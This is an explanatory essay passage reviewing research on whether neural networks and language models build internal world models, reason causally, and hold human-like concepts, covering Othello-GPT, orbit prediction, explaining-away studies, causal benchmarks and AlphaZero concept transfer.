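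In a simple case, a walker starts at position 1 on a line of five positions and can step left, step right or stay. "Right" and "right, right, left" both end at position 2. The researchers give each position an arbitrary label, 0 or 1, and train the network further on a few labelled sequences. If the network relies on position, it should give these two sequences the same label. Across many sets of arbitrary labels, it should also not consistently give matching labels to sequences that end at different positions.

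For orbits, the relevant state consists of the masses, relative positions and relative velocities. The network often made similar extrapolations for orbits in very different states, and its extrapolations often differed even when the states were very similar.

Vafa and colleagues then trained the network further to predict the gravitational force on each planet, and used a program that searches for formulas to find the law that best matched its answers. Newton's law says that the force F depends on the two masses and the distance r between them:

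F ∝ m₁ × m₂ / r²

For one sample of solar systems, the program found this instead:

F ∝ (sin(1 / sin(r − 0.24)) + 1.45) × 1 / (1/r + m₂)

For another sample, it found F ∝ cos(cos(2.19 × m₁)). The five samples produced five different formulas, none of which made physical sense. The same procedure recovered Newton's law every time when applied to a comparison model that had access to the true state.

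The comparison may be a little unfair, because the comparison model was given the planets' masses, while the network could learn very little about them from the planets' positions. A planet's mass has almost no effect on its path round a much heavier sun, because a heavier planet feels a stronger pull but also needs a stronger pull to change its course. But the missing information about mass cannot explain why three of the five formulas leave out distance. A network that used Newton's law should at least have made the force weaker further from the sun.

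The result shows that a network can predict motion very accurately without representing what causes it. But it doesn't rule out that networks can learn the law of gravity. Vafa and colleagues mention earlier work in which a network recovered that law from orbits, with Newton's laws of motion built into its design.

Their method also gave poor results for Othello. A network of the same general type as Othello-GPT scored 0.70 out of 1 for treating sequences that led to the same board alike, no better than a network with no previous training on Othello. This is compatible with the accurate linear probes, because a network can use a board to predict moves without relying on it when learning something else. We would expect a person who understood the game to do both.

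### Structure and shortcuts in the same network

Othello-GPT does not always use its internal representation of the board the same way to predict moves. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) summarises the usual account, in which the network first updates the board and then works out the legal moves from it. But Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg found that in the second half of the game, the correct moves often appeared in an earlier layer than the complete board. By then few empty squares are left and most of them are likely to be legal moves, so a simpler rule might be enough, such as checking whether an empty square has the opponent's discs around it.

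The network still uses its representation of the board late in the game. When Nanda and colleagues edited this representation at that stage, the average number of mistakes still fell from 1.988 to 0.112. They suggest that the network has several mechanisms for finding legal moves, perhaps with early layers producing a quick estimate that later layers correct using the board. The network is also least reliable late in the game. In *From States to Dynamics*, Cao, Hindupur and Ba (2026) found that the probability it gives to illegal moves increases as the game goes on, reaching 7.1% at move 58.

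Othello-GPT may compute the board from many small rules. Vafa and colleagues cite work that describes the network's computations as "bags of heuristics", which they contrast with a coherent world model. The contrast is probably too sharp. Othello-GPT has eight layers, and Nanda and colleagues point out that a network of this kind would need about 60 to replay the game one move at a time, so it has to do much of the work in parallel. A large set of local rules that together give the right board nearly every time could be a sensible way to do this, and the edits show that later layers use the result.

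The training data also matter. Li and colleagues trained a version of Othello-GPT on about 112,000 championship games, far fewer than the 20 million random ones, and its top prediction was an illegal move 5.17% of the time. Cao and colleagues report that a network trained on championship games could accept a move after one sequence and reject it after another that led to the same board. Replacing even a small fraction of its moves with other legal ones made most of the games it produced invalid. Random games include many strange positions, so a network trained on them has more to gain from representing the board accurately. Experts' games are much more alike, so a network trained on them can do well largely by relying on familiar sequences.

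Many of these shortcuts probably arise because training does little to make a network represent differences that do not affect the next token. When Vafa and colleagues trained networks to reconstruct Othello boards, the reconstructed boards often contained errors but still allowed the same legal moves as the real ones. Similarly, Beckmann and colleagues found that the taxi network tended to represent intersections with the same possible turns by similar vector directions. This made some mistakes harmless, because a turn that was possible at the wrong intersection was usually possible at the right one.

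These networks differ in what their vectors represent. The addition network has an exact rule. Othello-GPT and the taxi network have structured representations that they use, but not reliably in every situation. The orbit network predicts extremely well, but nobody has found the structure that explains the motion inside it. We could not have distinguished these networks by their good scores alone, and a bad score on unusual cases would have misled us about the taxi network.

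Editing Othello-GPT's internal board also tests whether the network can predict which moves would be legal if a disc were a different colour, and it usually can. Woodward connects understanding with the ability to answer what-if questions, but this is a limited one. The network cannot predict which moves would be legal if the rules changed, just as EQUATION cannot predict how fast things fall on the Moon.

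All four networks learned from data with a single, fully known set of rules. *Mechanistic Indicators* calls Othello-GPT a "fruit fly" experiment because the wider world, unlike this data, is open-ended and noisy. Most of a large language model's training text was written by people who knew different things, made mistakes and left out whatever seemed obvious. The experiments show that next-token prediction can produce internal models of a world that the network has never seen, which supports Keller and Eisenmann's point about simple training objectives. Separate tests are needed to establish whether a language model has such an internal model for a particular subject and uses it for a particular answer.

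## Causal and counterfactual reasoning in language models

The orbit network learned only from the positions of planets. A language model also trains on text explaining that gravity keeps the planets in orbit, so it could answer many questions about causes by repeating what people have written. If that is all it does, the common claim that people reason causally and language models only statistically is partly true.

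### Causal parrots

In *Causal Parrots*, Zečević, Willig and colleagues (2023) describe two ways to learn that air gets colder with altitude. One is to measure the temperature at many altitudes and infer that altitude affects temperature. The other is to look it up in Wikipedia. Both lead to the right answer, but Zečević and colleagues suggest that only the first amounts to understanding.

Different causal graphs can fit the same observations, as the example of wine and insomnia showed. There is a general theorem that, without causal assumptions, no amount of purely observational data can determine what an intervention would do. It is therefore puzzling that language models get such answers right. Zečević and colleagues argue that they can because text contains causal statements, many based on experiments, as well as observations, and a model can learn which statements tend to follow which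 questions. They conjecture that a model answers a causal question correctly only when the answer was in its training text and giving that answer minimised its training error.

Proving the conjecture would require identifying what put the causal facts into the text, then showing that these facts are the best answers under the training objective and that models give them. The researchers consider the first two steps nearly impossible, so they tested only the models' answers. GPT-3 could infer that A causes C if A causes B and B causes C, but it began to fail when the chain had six variables. GPT-4 got every chain right, though it may have been trained on the questions, which were already online.

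In *On the Reliability of Large Language Models for Causal Discovery*, Feng, Qu and colleagues studied OLMo and BLOOM, two models whose training text is public. The models were good at recognising causal relations that occurred often in that text. The conjecture predicts this, but the same would be true of a person who learns from books. Most people who know that smoking causes lung cancer have never seen the data, so learning causal facts from other people cannot be what separates models from us.

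A better test is whether a model can answer questions about a causal system that no existing text describes. Researchers can invent such a system, explain it in the prompt, and check that the model's answers change when the explanation does. Consistent success would refute the conjecture as stated, as long as the questions contained no clues that let the model answer without causal reasoning.

### When good decisions require a causal model

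Two theorems from Google DeepMind concern what an agent must have learned in order to succeed. *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) proves that an agent which makes good decisions under a large enough range of changes to its environment must have learned a causal model of that environment.

The wine example can illustrate the idea behind the proof. Suppose that an agent bets each evening on whether the person will sleep badly. With probability q, a fire alarm keeps the person awake all night. Otherwise, an experimenter makes them drink wine, and the probability of insomnia is 0.35, as calculated earlier. The agent knows q but not what will happen that night. The overall probability of a bad night is

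q + (1 − q) × 0.35

which passes 0.5 when q is about 0.23. An agent that always makes the best bet will switch from "sleeps well" to "sleeps badly" at this point, so anyone who watches its bets can work backwards to 0.35. If the experimenter takes the wine away instead, the agent should switch at the same point, which reveals that the wine makes no difference. An agent that relied on the correlation would use 0.5 for evenings with wine and 0.2 for evenings without, and would switch in the wrong places. Richens and Everitt show that enough switching points of this kind determine the whole causal graph of the things that affect the agent's success, along with its probabilities.

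The theorem has demanding assumptions. The agent must perform well under interventions on every relevant variable and under random mixtures of these interventions. Its decisions must not affect the environment, although Richens and Everitt expect this restriction could be lifted. The best decision must depend on the state of the environment, and the result can fail in a few finely balanced cases. If the agent is slightly worse than optimal, its decisions determine only an approximate causal model, which may leave out weak causes.

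Their example is a doctor who moves to a ward where all the patients have had an unfamiliar treatment. To assess these patients well without trial and error, the doctor must know roughly how the treatment affects their diseases and how the diseases cause symptoms. A medical AI that could do the same would need a similar causal model.

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, prove a related result about agents that pursue goals with several steps. Let p be the true probability that a particular action in one state leads to another state. Suppose that the agent can pursue goals of up to n steps and that its success rate is at least 1 − δ times that of the best possible agent. Its choices then determine an estimate of p with an error of at most

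√( 2p(1 − p) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

If p is 0.5 and δ is 0.1, the error is at most 0.07 for goals of 101 steps. For goals of two steps the limit is 0.75, which is too loose to be useful. An agent that optimizes only for the immediate result of its next action does not need a world model.

This proof assumes that the environment has finitely many states, that the agent can observe and reach all of them, and that the environment's rules never change. It also requires the agent to have less causal knowledge than the 2024 theorem does. To plan, an agent must predict what follows its actions, but it doesn't need to know which of two simultaneous events causes the other.

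According to both theorems, if a system is competent across a sufficiently wide range of situations, its behaviour must contain the relevant information. Neither theorem shows that any particular language model has a causal model. Someone would still have to show that the language model is that competent, and a high score on familiar questions is not enough. Long tasks done by agents built on language models are more relevant to the 2025 theorem, but they usually take place in changing environments that the agent sees only in part. Richens and colleagues say that their result does not establish whether an agent uses the model, for example to plan. Mistakes do not prove that a system lacks a causal model either, because it might have a good model and plan badly.

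### Explaining away

Psychologists have a simpler test for causal reasoning, which also works on language models. Suppose either burnt toast or steam from a kettle can set off a kitchen smoke alarm. Hearing the alarm makes burnt toast more likely. Learning that the kettle was steaming then makes burnt toast less likely again, because the steam may account for the alarm. This inference is called explaining away. A mind that only associated things with one another would have no reason to make it, since toast, steam and the alarm all go together.

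How much less likely the toast becomes depends on how the causes combine. The usual assumption is a formula called the noisy-OR:

P(alarm) = 1 − (1 − b) × (1 − m₁)^C₁ × (1 − m₂)^C₂

C₁ is 1 if there is burnt toast and 0 if there isn't, and C₂ is defined the same way for steam. The strengths m₁ and m₂ are the probabilities that each cause, when present, sets off the alarm. The background rate b is the probability that something else does. The formula multiplies the chances that each possible trigger fails, then subtracts the result from 1.

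Let each cause be present half of the time, independently of the other, with a strength of 0.8 and no background cause. The alarm then goes off with a probability of 0.8 if one cause is present, 0.96 if both are, and 0 if neither is. These four situations are equally common, so the alarm goes off 64% of the time overall. The situations with burnt toast account for 44 of those 64 points, so the alarm raises the probability of burnt toast from 0.5 to 44/64, or about 0.69. If we then learn that there was steam, we only have to compare the situation with both causes and the one with steam alone:

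0.96 / (0.96 + 0.8) = 0.55

If we learn instead that there was no steam, the toast must have burnt, because nothing else could have set off the alarm. Researchers measure explaining away by subtracting the probability of one cause when the other is present from its probability when the other is absent, which here gives 1 − 0.55 = 0.45.

### People and models on the same problems

In an experiment published in 2017, Bob Rehder and Michael Waldmann gave problems of this form to 48 students at New York University. The students learned, for example, that high urbanisation and low interest in religion each cause high socio-economic mobility. They then judged, from 0 to 100, how likely one of these was, given information about the others. There were 11 types of question, set in sociology, economics or the weather. The students explained away only weakly, with a difference of about 0.1.

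Dettki, Lake and colleagues (2025) put the same questions to four models in *Do Large Language Models Reason Causally Like Us?* GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus explained away more than the students did. GPT-3.5 and Gemini-Pro wrongly treated the presence of one cause as a reason to expect the other. All four models are now old. A larger study, *Causal Strengths and Leaky Beliefs* (Dettki, 2025), found that 27 of 30 models explained away and that 24 did so more than people.

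The most extensive comparison is *Do LLMs Share Human-Like Biases?* (Dettki, Wu and Rehder, 2026), which tested more than 20 models. Again, most models explained away much more than people did. They were also better at treating the causes as independent. Before we know whether the alarm has gone off, steam should not change our judgment about the toast. But the students tended to think one cause was more likely when the other was present, while most models gave about the same answer either way.

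The researchers then estimated the causal strengths and background rate that best fitted each set of answers. For most models, the stated causes were strong and the background rate was low. Gemini 2.5 Pro's answers fitted causes that were almost certain to produce the effect, with almost no chance of anything else producing it. The students' answers fitted weaker causes and a greater role for factors that the problem did not mention.

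The models follow the stated graph more closely than people do, and at the very least the results count against the idea that models only associate. They don't show that the models reason about causes better than people, because the problems gave no probabilities and so there were no correct numbers to compare the answers with. How much explaining away is appropriate depends on what else could have caused the effect. The following table adds a background rate of 0.5 to the kitchen example.

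| What we know | Probability of burnt toast, no background cause | Probability of burnt toast, background rate 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| The alarm went off | 0.69 | 0.57 |
| It went off and there was steam | 0.55 | 0.52 |
| It went off and there was no steam | 1 | 0.64 |
| Amount of explaining away | 0.45 | 0.12 |

Somebody who thinks that the alarm often goes off for other reasons should therefore explain away about as weakly as the students did. Expecting other causes is sensible when reasoning about socio-economic mobility, which has more than two. In a hospital, a model that treats the causes in its prompt as the only ones could do worse than a person, because the patient may have a condition that nobody has mentioned. Dettki likewise warns that a low background rate isn't always best.

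The students' openness to other causes doesn't justify all their answers. A high background rate is no reason to think that burnt toast is more likely when the kettle is steaming. The students might have suspected that the two causes shared a cause, as urbanisation and low interest in religion plausibly do, but the instructions described them as independent. The answer format may also have affected how much the students and models differed, because the students used a slider that started at 50, whereas the models typed a number.

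Another possibility is that the models have learned how to solve a standard type of problem. Explaining away is a textbook topic, and a prompt with two independent causes and one effect looks much like an exercise. To reduce the influence of familiar subjects, the 2026 study replaced the variables with random strings such as "u8jzPde0Ig". It also added irrelevant sentences to some prompts. Gemini 2.5 Pro's answers changed little. Many other models explained away less when the prompt contained irrelevant text, but largely recovered when asked to reason step by step.

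The random strings make it very unlikely that the models were reciting facts about the variables, but they leave the form of the exercise unchanged. The prompts also did not say whether to consider unmentioned causes. A useful next experiment would tell both people and models either that other causes are common or that there are none. If people explained away more when told there were no other causes, this would support the view that they had been allowing for such causes. If models explained away less when told that other causes were common, their performance would be harder to dismiss as a fixed routine. People's answers to the problems with random strings and irrelevant text would also help, but nobody has collected them.

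### What would have happened

Counterfactual questions are about what would have happened if something had been different. Astorga, Kriz and van der Schaar (2026) explain in *CauSim* that such questions are hard even for someone who knows all the rules, because that person must still infer the hidden conditions from what actually happened, make the imagined change, and then work out its effects.

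Suppose that there was both burnt toast and steam, and the alarm went off. Steam sets off the alarm 80% of the time, and the alarm goes off 96% of the time when both causes are present. The probability that it would have gone off without the burnt toast is therefore 0.8 / 0.96, or about 0.83. This is higher than 0.8 because knowing that the alarm went off makes it slightly more likely that the steam was enough on this occasion.

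The best-known test of causal and counterfactual reasoning in language models is CLadder, which Zhijing Jin and colleagues released in 2023. A program generates yes-or-no questions from causal graphs and calculates the answers. Some questions contradict common sense or use invented words, so models can't rely on remembered facts. According to *CRAwDAD* (2025), GPT-4 originally scored 70.4% overall and 62.05% on the counterfactual questions. Current reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, regularly score above 90%.

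Clarke, Karn and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Causal Reasoning in LLMs*, doubt that this improvement reflects better causal reasoning. Many CLadder questions give the probability of an outcome with and without some factor, then ask whether introducing the factor would make the outcome more likely. Comparing the two probabilities would give the wrong answer in the wine example, but it nearly always gives the right one in CLadder. A random forest, a simple classifier that combines many decision trees, reached 87% accuracy using only superficial features of the questions. Deleting the description of the causal graph and the background conditions lowered the accuracy of five leading models by no more than 4.2 percentage points.

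This is stronger evidence against the test than against the models. A model without the graph can compare the two numbers instead, and its success in doing so doesn't show that it ignores the graph when it has one. Other results count more against the models. Nobody could calculate the answers once the probabilities were removed, yet the models still scored 11 to 21 points above chance, perhaps because they had learned CLadder's patterns from copies of its questions online. Tiny changes to a question could also greatly affect accuracy. On one question, GPT-5.2 was right every time until the researchers removed "hard" from "hard-working", and then it was almost always wrong, which no causal model of the situation would explain.

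Clarke and colleagues also tried CounterBench, a newer set of counterfactual questions with abstract variable names. When they asked for one-word answers, the leading models scored between 48.6% and 52.2%, about what guessing would achieve, but the random forest they had trained on CLadder scored 79.1%. CounterBench must therefore have superficial patterns too, and a high score on it would not have been good evidence of causal reasoning either. *Better Think Thrice* (2026) instead checks whether a model's answers remain consistent with one another under hypothetical changes.

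Open-ended questions avoid yes-or-no shortcuts, but the answers are harder to mark. In *The Illusion of What If*, Wang, Du and colleagues (2026) asked six models 220 questions, such as what would have happened if smartphones had never caught on. GPT-5.4 marked the answers, partly on whether the text supported each causal step and partly on whether the answer covered what a good explanation should. GPT-5.5 scored highest, with 64.62 out of 100. All the models did better on science and technology than on history and society. The most common fault in weak answers was a missing link between the imagined change and its supposed consequences.

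It is hard to know how bad a score of 64.62 is, because Wang and colleagues do not report a human score for comparison. Most people can give only a shallow explanation of how a zip works, so few would be likely to score near 100 on the history of a world without smartphones. The scores also depend much more on whether an explanation is coherent than on whether it is true.

The mistakes models make on counterfactual questions have changed over time. In *CausalT5k* (2026), GPT-3.5 invented causal mechanisms in 27.5% of the cases examined, and GPT-5.2 in 5.5%. But 15% of the time, GPT-5.2 gave a conditional answer even though the case was clear. On the problems about two causes, most models did nearly the opposite, taking the description at face value and considering little beyond it. So neither "too strict" nor "too cautious" accurately describes how language models in general treat causes.

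The most direct evidence against the parrot conjecture comes from training. Astorga and colleagues had language models write small simulated worlds as computer programs, using meaningless four-letter strings as variable names. Running a program gives the correct answer to any question about what would happen, or would have happened, in its world. Models trained on these questions became better at causal questions about medical material that was not in that training, and at tests written by other researchers. Clarke and colleagues found that training on CLadder also raises scores on CLadder, but a model could achieve that by learning the quirks of one question generator. Learning such quirks is a much weaker explanation for improvement on unrelated material. The models could not have found the medical answers among facts about nonsense words, so they must have learned something about how to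 work through a causal system. The experiment was not designed to measure how much of this skill a model acquires from ordinary text.

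## How the models' concepts compare with people's

A language model could reason well about causes while using concepts that divide up the world differently from ours. Psychologists have measured people's concepts since the 1970s, when Eleanor Rosch found that people consider some members of a category more typical than others. A robin, for example, seems a more typical bird than a penguin. Researchers have compared these measurements with language models' vectors and answers.

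### Robins, penguins and compression

Shani, Soffer and colleagues (2025), in *From Tokens to Thoughts*, digitised three classic studies in which people had judged 1,049 items in 34 categories, such as birds and furniture. They took vectors for the same items from more than 40 models and sorted them with k-means, a standard method that groups nearby vectors into a chosen number of clusters. They scored how well the clusters matched the human categories on a scale where 0 is a chance match and 1 is a perfect one. At each model's best layer, the score was typically about 0.55. Model size made little difference, and a version of BERT with 340 million weights scored 0.60, at least as high as models a hundred times larger.

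The models did much worse on typicality. People consider a robin a more typical bird than a penguin, and the simplest way for a model's vectors to reflect this would be for "robin" to be closer to "bird" than "penguin" is. Shani and colleagues ranked items by their closeness to the category name and compared the rankings with people's. A correlation of 1 would mean identical rankings and 0 no relationship. BERT reached 0.38, but most models of the kind used in chatbots stayed below 0.15.

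Like a failed probe, this result does not show that the models lack information about typicality, because they could store it along a direction that has little effect on the overall distance between vectors. The researchers also needed access to the vectors, so they could not test closed models such as GPT-5 or Claude.

They also compared how efficiently people and models group things. Large categories save information, but lumping unlike things together loses meaning. Their measure adds the two costs, so a lower total is better:

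L = complexity + β × spread

Complexity measures, in bits, how much knowing an item's category narrows down which item it is. For N items, it is log₂ N minus the average over all items of log₂ of the size of the item's category. Spread is the average squared distance between an item's vector and the centre of its category. Shani and colleagues set β to 1.

Suppose a model places four animals on a line, with the robin at 1, the sparrow at 2, the penguin at 6 and the trout at 7, perhaps because penguins and trout both swim.

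| Grouping | Complexity | Spread | L |
|---|---|---|---|
| All four together | 0 | 6.5 | 6.5 |
| Robin, sparrow and penguin; trout | 0.81 | 3.5 | 4.31 |
| Robin and sparrow; penguin and trout | 1 | 0.25 | 1.25 |
| Each animal alone | 2 | 0 | 2 |

The most efficient grouping puts the penguin with the trout. The human grouping is much less efficient because the penguin is so far from the other birds. In the real data, Shani and colleagues also found that the models' clusters always scored better than the human categories. They conclude that models compress aggressively, while people keep "inefficient" categories that preserve nuance and support flexible reasoning.

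It is hard to draw such a strong conclusion from this measure. K-means looks for the clusters with the least spread, and spread is one of the two quantities that the measure penalises. Nobody chose the human categories to minimise the spread of a model's vectors, so they would probably have scored worse even if the model's concepts were very like ours. As with sparse autoencoders, the clusters may also reflect the method more than the model. In the example, one could call the model's grouping efficient or say that it misplaces the penguin. People class penguins with robins because of shared features such as feathers and egg-laying, and this grouping lets people guess further facts about an unfamiliar bird.

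### What text leaves out

In *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features*, Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025) examined how the models' concepts differ from people's. They asked GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Google's PaLM and Gemini to rate about 4,442 words on 18 dimensions, and compared the models' ratings with those of thousands of people. Six dimensions were about the senses, such as how much people experience a flower by smelling it, and five were about movements of different body parts. The other seven included how pleasant, exciting or easy to imagine something is.

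For each model and dimension, the researchers checked whether the model agreed with individual people less than people agreed with one another.

| Kind of dimension | Comparisons | No sign that the model agreed less |
|---|---|---|
| Neither senses nor movement | 28 | 16 |
| Senses | 24 | 4 |
| Movement | 20 | 2 |

GPT-4 had all six of the successes on the senses and movement. GPT-4 and Gemini had trained on images as well as text, while GPT-3.5 and PaLM had trained only on text. GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 mostly on dimensions that people's ratings link to sight, such as how easy something is to imagine. The strength of a dimension's link to sight accounted for about 70% of the variation in this improvement, and for 26% when Gemini was compared with PaLM.

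Images therefore seem to help, but they probably aren't the whole explanation. GPT-4 also caught up with people on taste, which has almost no link to sight in the human ratings, so it may have learned more from text. Ciaccio and Rinaldi (2025), in *Refining the multimodality of semantic representations*, also ask how much information about sensory experience language already contains. *Contextualized sensorimotor norms* cites a study by Wu and colleagues in which further training on some of the human ratings substantially improved models' judgments. This training might have supplied missing knowledge or taught the models to express knowledge they already had.

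Newer models still answer open-ended questions differently from people. In *The Grounding Gap*, Chlapanis, Menis Mastromichalakis and Papadimitriou (2026) asked 21 models for four properties or situations that came to mind for each of 293 abstract nouns. For "art", a person might think of a colourful painting, a feeling of awe or a favourite concert. The models gave more verbal associations than people did, and fewer emotions and other inner states.

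The researchers also checked whether models and people gave each kind of answer for the same words. The best model's average correlation with people was about 0.38, and GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were between 0.25 and 0.31. Two groups of people would correlate with each other at about 0.97, though one person's answers would match less well because that figure is for group averages. Random variation in the models' answers can't explain the gap, because the models agreed with one another much more than with people.

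When the researchers instead asked for ratings on named dimensions, the best model came within about 0.1 of the human level. The models evidently contain a good deal of emotional and sensory information about abstract words but use it less than people do. This difference in how they use a concept is not necessarily a mistake, since it isn't wrong to think of "fairness" before "anger" on reading "justice".

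### Whether networks converge

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) proposes that the representations of different networks, whether learned from text or from images, are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. If this is right, and if human concepts reflect the same reality, the models' concepts might become more like people's as the models improve.

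One test used 1,024 images with captions. For each image, the researchers used a vision model to find the ten most similar images, and a language model to find the ten captions most similar to the image's own caption. They then counted how many of those ten captions belonged to those ten images. The overlap was greater for stronger language models.

Koepke, Zverev and colleagues argue in *Back into Plato's Cave* (2026) that a collection this small can reveal only coarse agreement. If it contains few cars, both models will match a car with the same few. In a larger collection, the vision model's closest match may be a car in the same pose, while the language model's is a caption about the same make of car. For one pair of models, the overlap fell from 13.5% with 1,024 examples to 0.8% with 15 million. The overlap between two language models, or between two vision models, stayed much larger.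 The agreement between text and images was stable only when the researchers compared much larger neighbourhoods, containing the closest 1% of examples. The upward trend also did not continue among recent language models when the researchers measured their strength with tests of reasoning and knowledge.

Similarity between language models is not clear evidence that they are converging on reality either. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) reports a similarity score of 0.864 for untrained models and 0.612 for trained ones. Untrained models have learned nothing about the world, so their similarity must come from how they are built and the inputs they share.

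The dispute continues, partly because the measures are hard to interpret. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, corrected for the tendency of larger networks to get higher similarity scores. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) summarises their results: the growth in overall similarity largely disappeared, but models were still increasingly alike in which items they placed near each other. Koepke and colleagues reply that those neighbourhoods were coarse too. *From Plato to Aristotle* (October 2026) finds that the correction can remove the signs of overall convergence, which would leave the question open. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) calls the evidence for convergence "overwhelming" but accepts that there is no consensus on what the networks converge to.

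The best-supported claim is that networks trained on different kinds of data share broad categories but arrange the details differently. Shani and colleagues' comparison of models with people suggests a similar pattern.

### Correct definitions and wrong examples

Differences in detail between models' concepts and people's matter for testing. In *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025) describe models that could define an ABAB rhyme scheme but not write in one. The title refers to Potemkin villages, façades built to look like real settlements.

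An exam covers only a tiny fraction of the possible questions about a concept. It works for people because they misunderstand concepts in a limited number of ways. Somebody who thinks that a haiku has lines of five, eight and five syllables will get haikus wrong in the same way every time, and a few questions will expose the mistake. Mancoridis and colleagues call a minimal set of questions that exposes every human misunderstanding a keystone. Let f be a person's interpretation of a concept, which labels each possible use as valid or invalid, and let f* be the correct interpretation. A set of questions S is a keystone if, for every interpretation f that a person might have,

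if f(x) = f*(x) for every x in S, then f = f*

This guarantee covers only human interpretations. A model could answer every question in S correctly and still have an interpretation that no person would have and that leads to wrong answers on other questions. A test written for people is therefore a sound test of a model's understanding only if the model's possible misunderstandings are like ours. This explains more precisely why GPT-4's bar exam result was weaker evidence of understanding than a graduate's.

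To find out how often this happens, the researchers tested seven models on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology. The models' definitions were correct 94.2% of the time. After defining a concept correctly, the models failed 40% of the time when producing an example of it and 40% of the time when editing one. They misclassified a little over a quarter of the examples, which was reported as a failure rate of 0.55 on a scale where 1 means guessing.

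The experiment had no human comparison group. Mancoridis and colleagues argue that people who understood the concepts would not make such mistakes. This is convincing for rhymes but less so for psychological biases, where the models had to judge posts from Reddit. Many students can define the sunk cost fallacy and still miss it in somebody's account of an argument, so a correct definition may not be enough to show understanding in people either. The researchers partly addressed this by also requiring several correct classifications before crediting a model with the concept. Models that met this requirement did only modestly better on further examples.

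They also asked models to produce an example of a concept and later judge whether the example fit the concept. On a scale where 0 means perfect consistency and 1 means guessing, GPT-4o scored 0.64. Two reasoning models, OpenAI's o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, did far better, scoring 0.03 and 0.04.

Models with this kind of consistency still showed the other failures. In another test, models wrote and answered new questions related to ones they had got right, then graded the answers. Claude 3.5, for instance, correctly worked out that two people were third cousins, then marked its own answer wrong. On a similar scale, o3-mini's failure rate was 0.66 and DeepSeek-R1's was 0.50, both higher than GPT-4o's 0.46. DeepSeek-R1 was also no better than average at producing examples and worse than average at editing them.

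There seem to be no published results on these tests for 2026 models. The closest recent evidence is Chlapanis and colleagues' finding that models contain more information about the emotional side of words than they use. But the failing there is an unusual association, which is much less serious than a wrong answer.

### Concepts that grandmasters could learn

A non-human concept can also be better than ours. AlphaZero, whose intuition Mitchell and Krakauer called "alien", learned chess by playing against itself. In *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (2022), McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues were able to read many human chess concepts from its network, although it had never seen a human game. Presumably the game makes those concepts useful to any strong player. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (2025), Schut, Tomašev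 and colleagues looked for concepts that AlphaZero had and people lacked.

AlphaZero combines a network with a search through possible moves. For each position, the search provides a preferred sequence of moves and some worse ones. Schut and colleagues looked for a vector v such that, at each step,

v · z⁺ ≥ v · z⁻

where z⁺ is the network's activations along the preferred sequence and z⁻ is its activations along a worse one. Of the vectors that met this condition, they chose the one whose numbers had the smallest total size, ignoring signs, which tends to make most of the numbers zero. The result is a candidate for something that AlphaZero's plan increases. For plans that avoid something, they reversed the inequality.

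To filter the candidate concepts, the researchers trained an earlier version of AlphaZero on positions that illustrated each one and checked whether it then chose better moves in new positions of the same kind. This eliminated 97.6% of the candidates. They removed 27.1% of the remainder because patterns from human games could account for those concepts about as well as patterns from AlphaZero's games.

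Four grandmasters tested the remaining concepts. According to the longer 2023 version of the study, the grandmasters were Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave. Each solved a set of puzzles, studied AlphaZero's solutions and then tried new puzzles based on the same concepts. Nobody told them what the concepts were.

| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after |
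|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Altogether, they solved 25% of the puzzles before and 47% after. In one puzzle, a grandmaster moved a bishop directly to a natural square. AlphaZero first used the bishop to provoke a pawn move, then retreated it to that square. The pawn move weakened the opponent's king, which made it possible to sacrifice the queen later for a long-term advantage.

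The study was very small and had no control group that practised on unrelated puzzles. Schut and colleagues acknowledge that the grandmasters may have learned only to look for stranger moves. Performance improved on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and got worse on two. A grandmaster apparently failed to learn a concept that involved valuing space over material, and the researchers suggest that people give more priority to other things, such as the king's safety.

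If the result holds up, people can learn an alien concept from examples, even one that is absent from human play and has no name. But the study can't show how much of AlphaZero's knowledge people could learn, because the researchers had already discarded the concepts they could not teach to another version of AlphaZero.

It is also uncertain how much of this applies to language models. They learn from human writing, so their concepts probably start out closer to ours than those of a network trained only by playing itself. The method used AlphaZero's search to identify better sequences of moves, and most questions people ask a chatbot have no equivalent of that search. Chess games also have winners, so the researchers had good reason to trust AlphaZero's unusual choices. If a language model's vectors group penguins with trout, we can't tell from the vectors alone whether the grouping reflects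 a useful similarity or a mistake. The method might transfer more easily to mathematics or programming, where a computer can check the answers, but Schut and colleagues did not try it on any system other than AlphaZero.

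## Whether the vectors are about anything

A model that groups penguins with trout has made a mistake only if its vectors are about penguins. If they are about the word "penguin", the grouping might accurately reflect how people use the word. Similarly, a vector that is active whenever a text mentions dogs might represent dogs, the word "dog" and its synonyms, or nothing.

Philosophers distinguish two kinds of intentionality, the property of being about something. The ink marks in a dog-breeding manual are about dogs because people read them that way, so their intentionality is derived. A person's thought about a dog seems to have original intentionality, because it is about the dog without anyone having to interpret it. A chatbot's sentences have at least derived intentionality, and the dispute is over whether the vectors behind them have original intentionality.

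### The room, the dictionary and the octopus

In *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980), John Searle, who knows no Chinese, imagines himself locked in a room with a rule book in English. When people pass in Chinese writing, he looks up the shapes and passes back the ones the rules prescribe. The people outside think they are corresponding with a Chinese speaker, but Searle understands none of it. Since a computer also only manipulates symbols according to rules, he concludes that running a program can never be enough for understanding.

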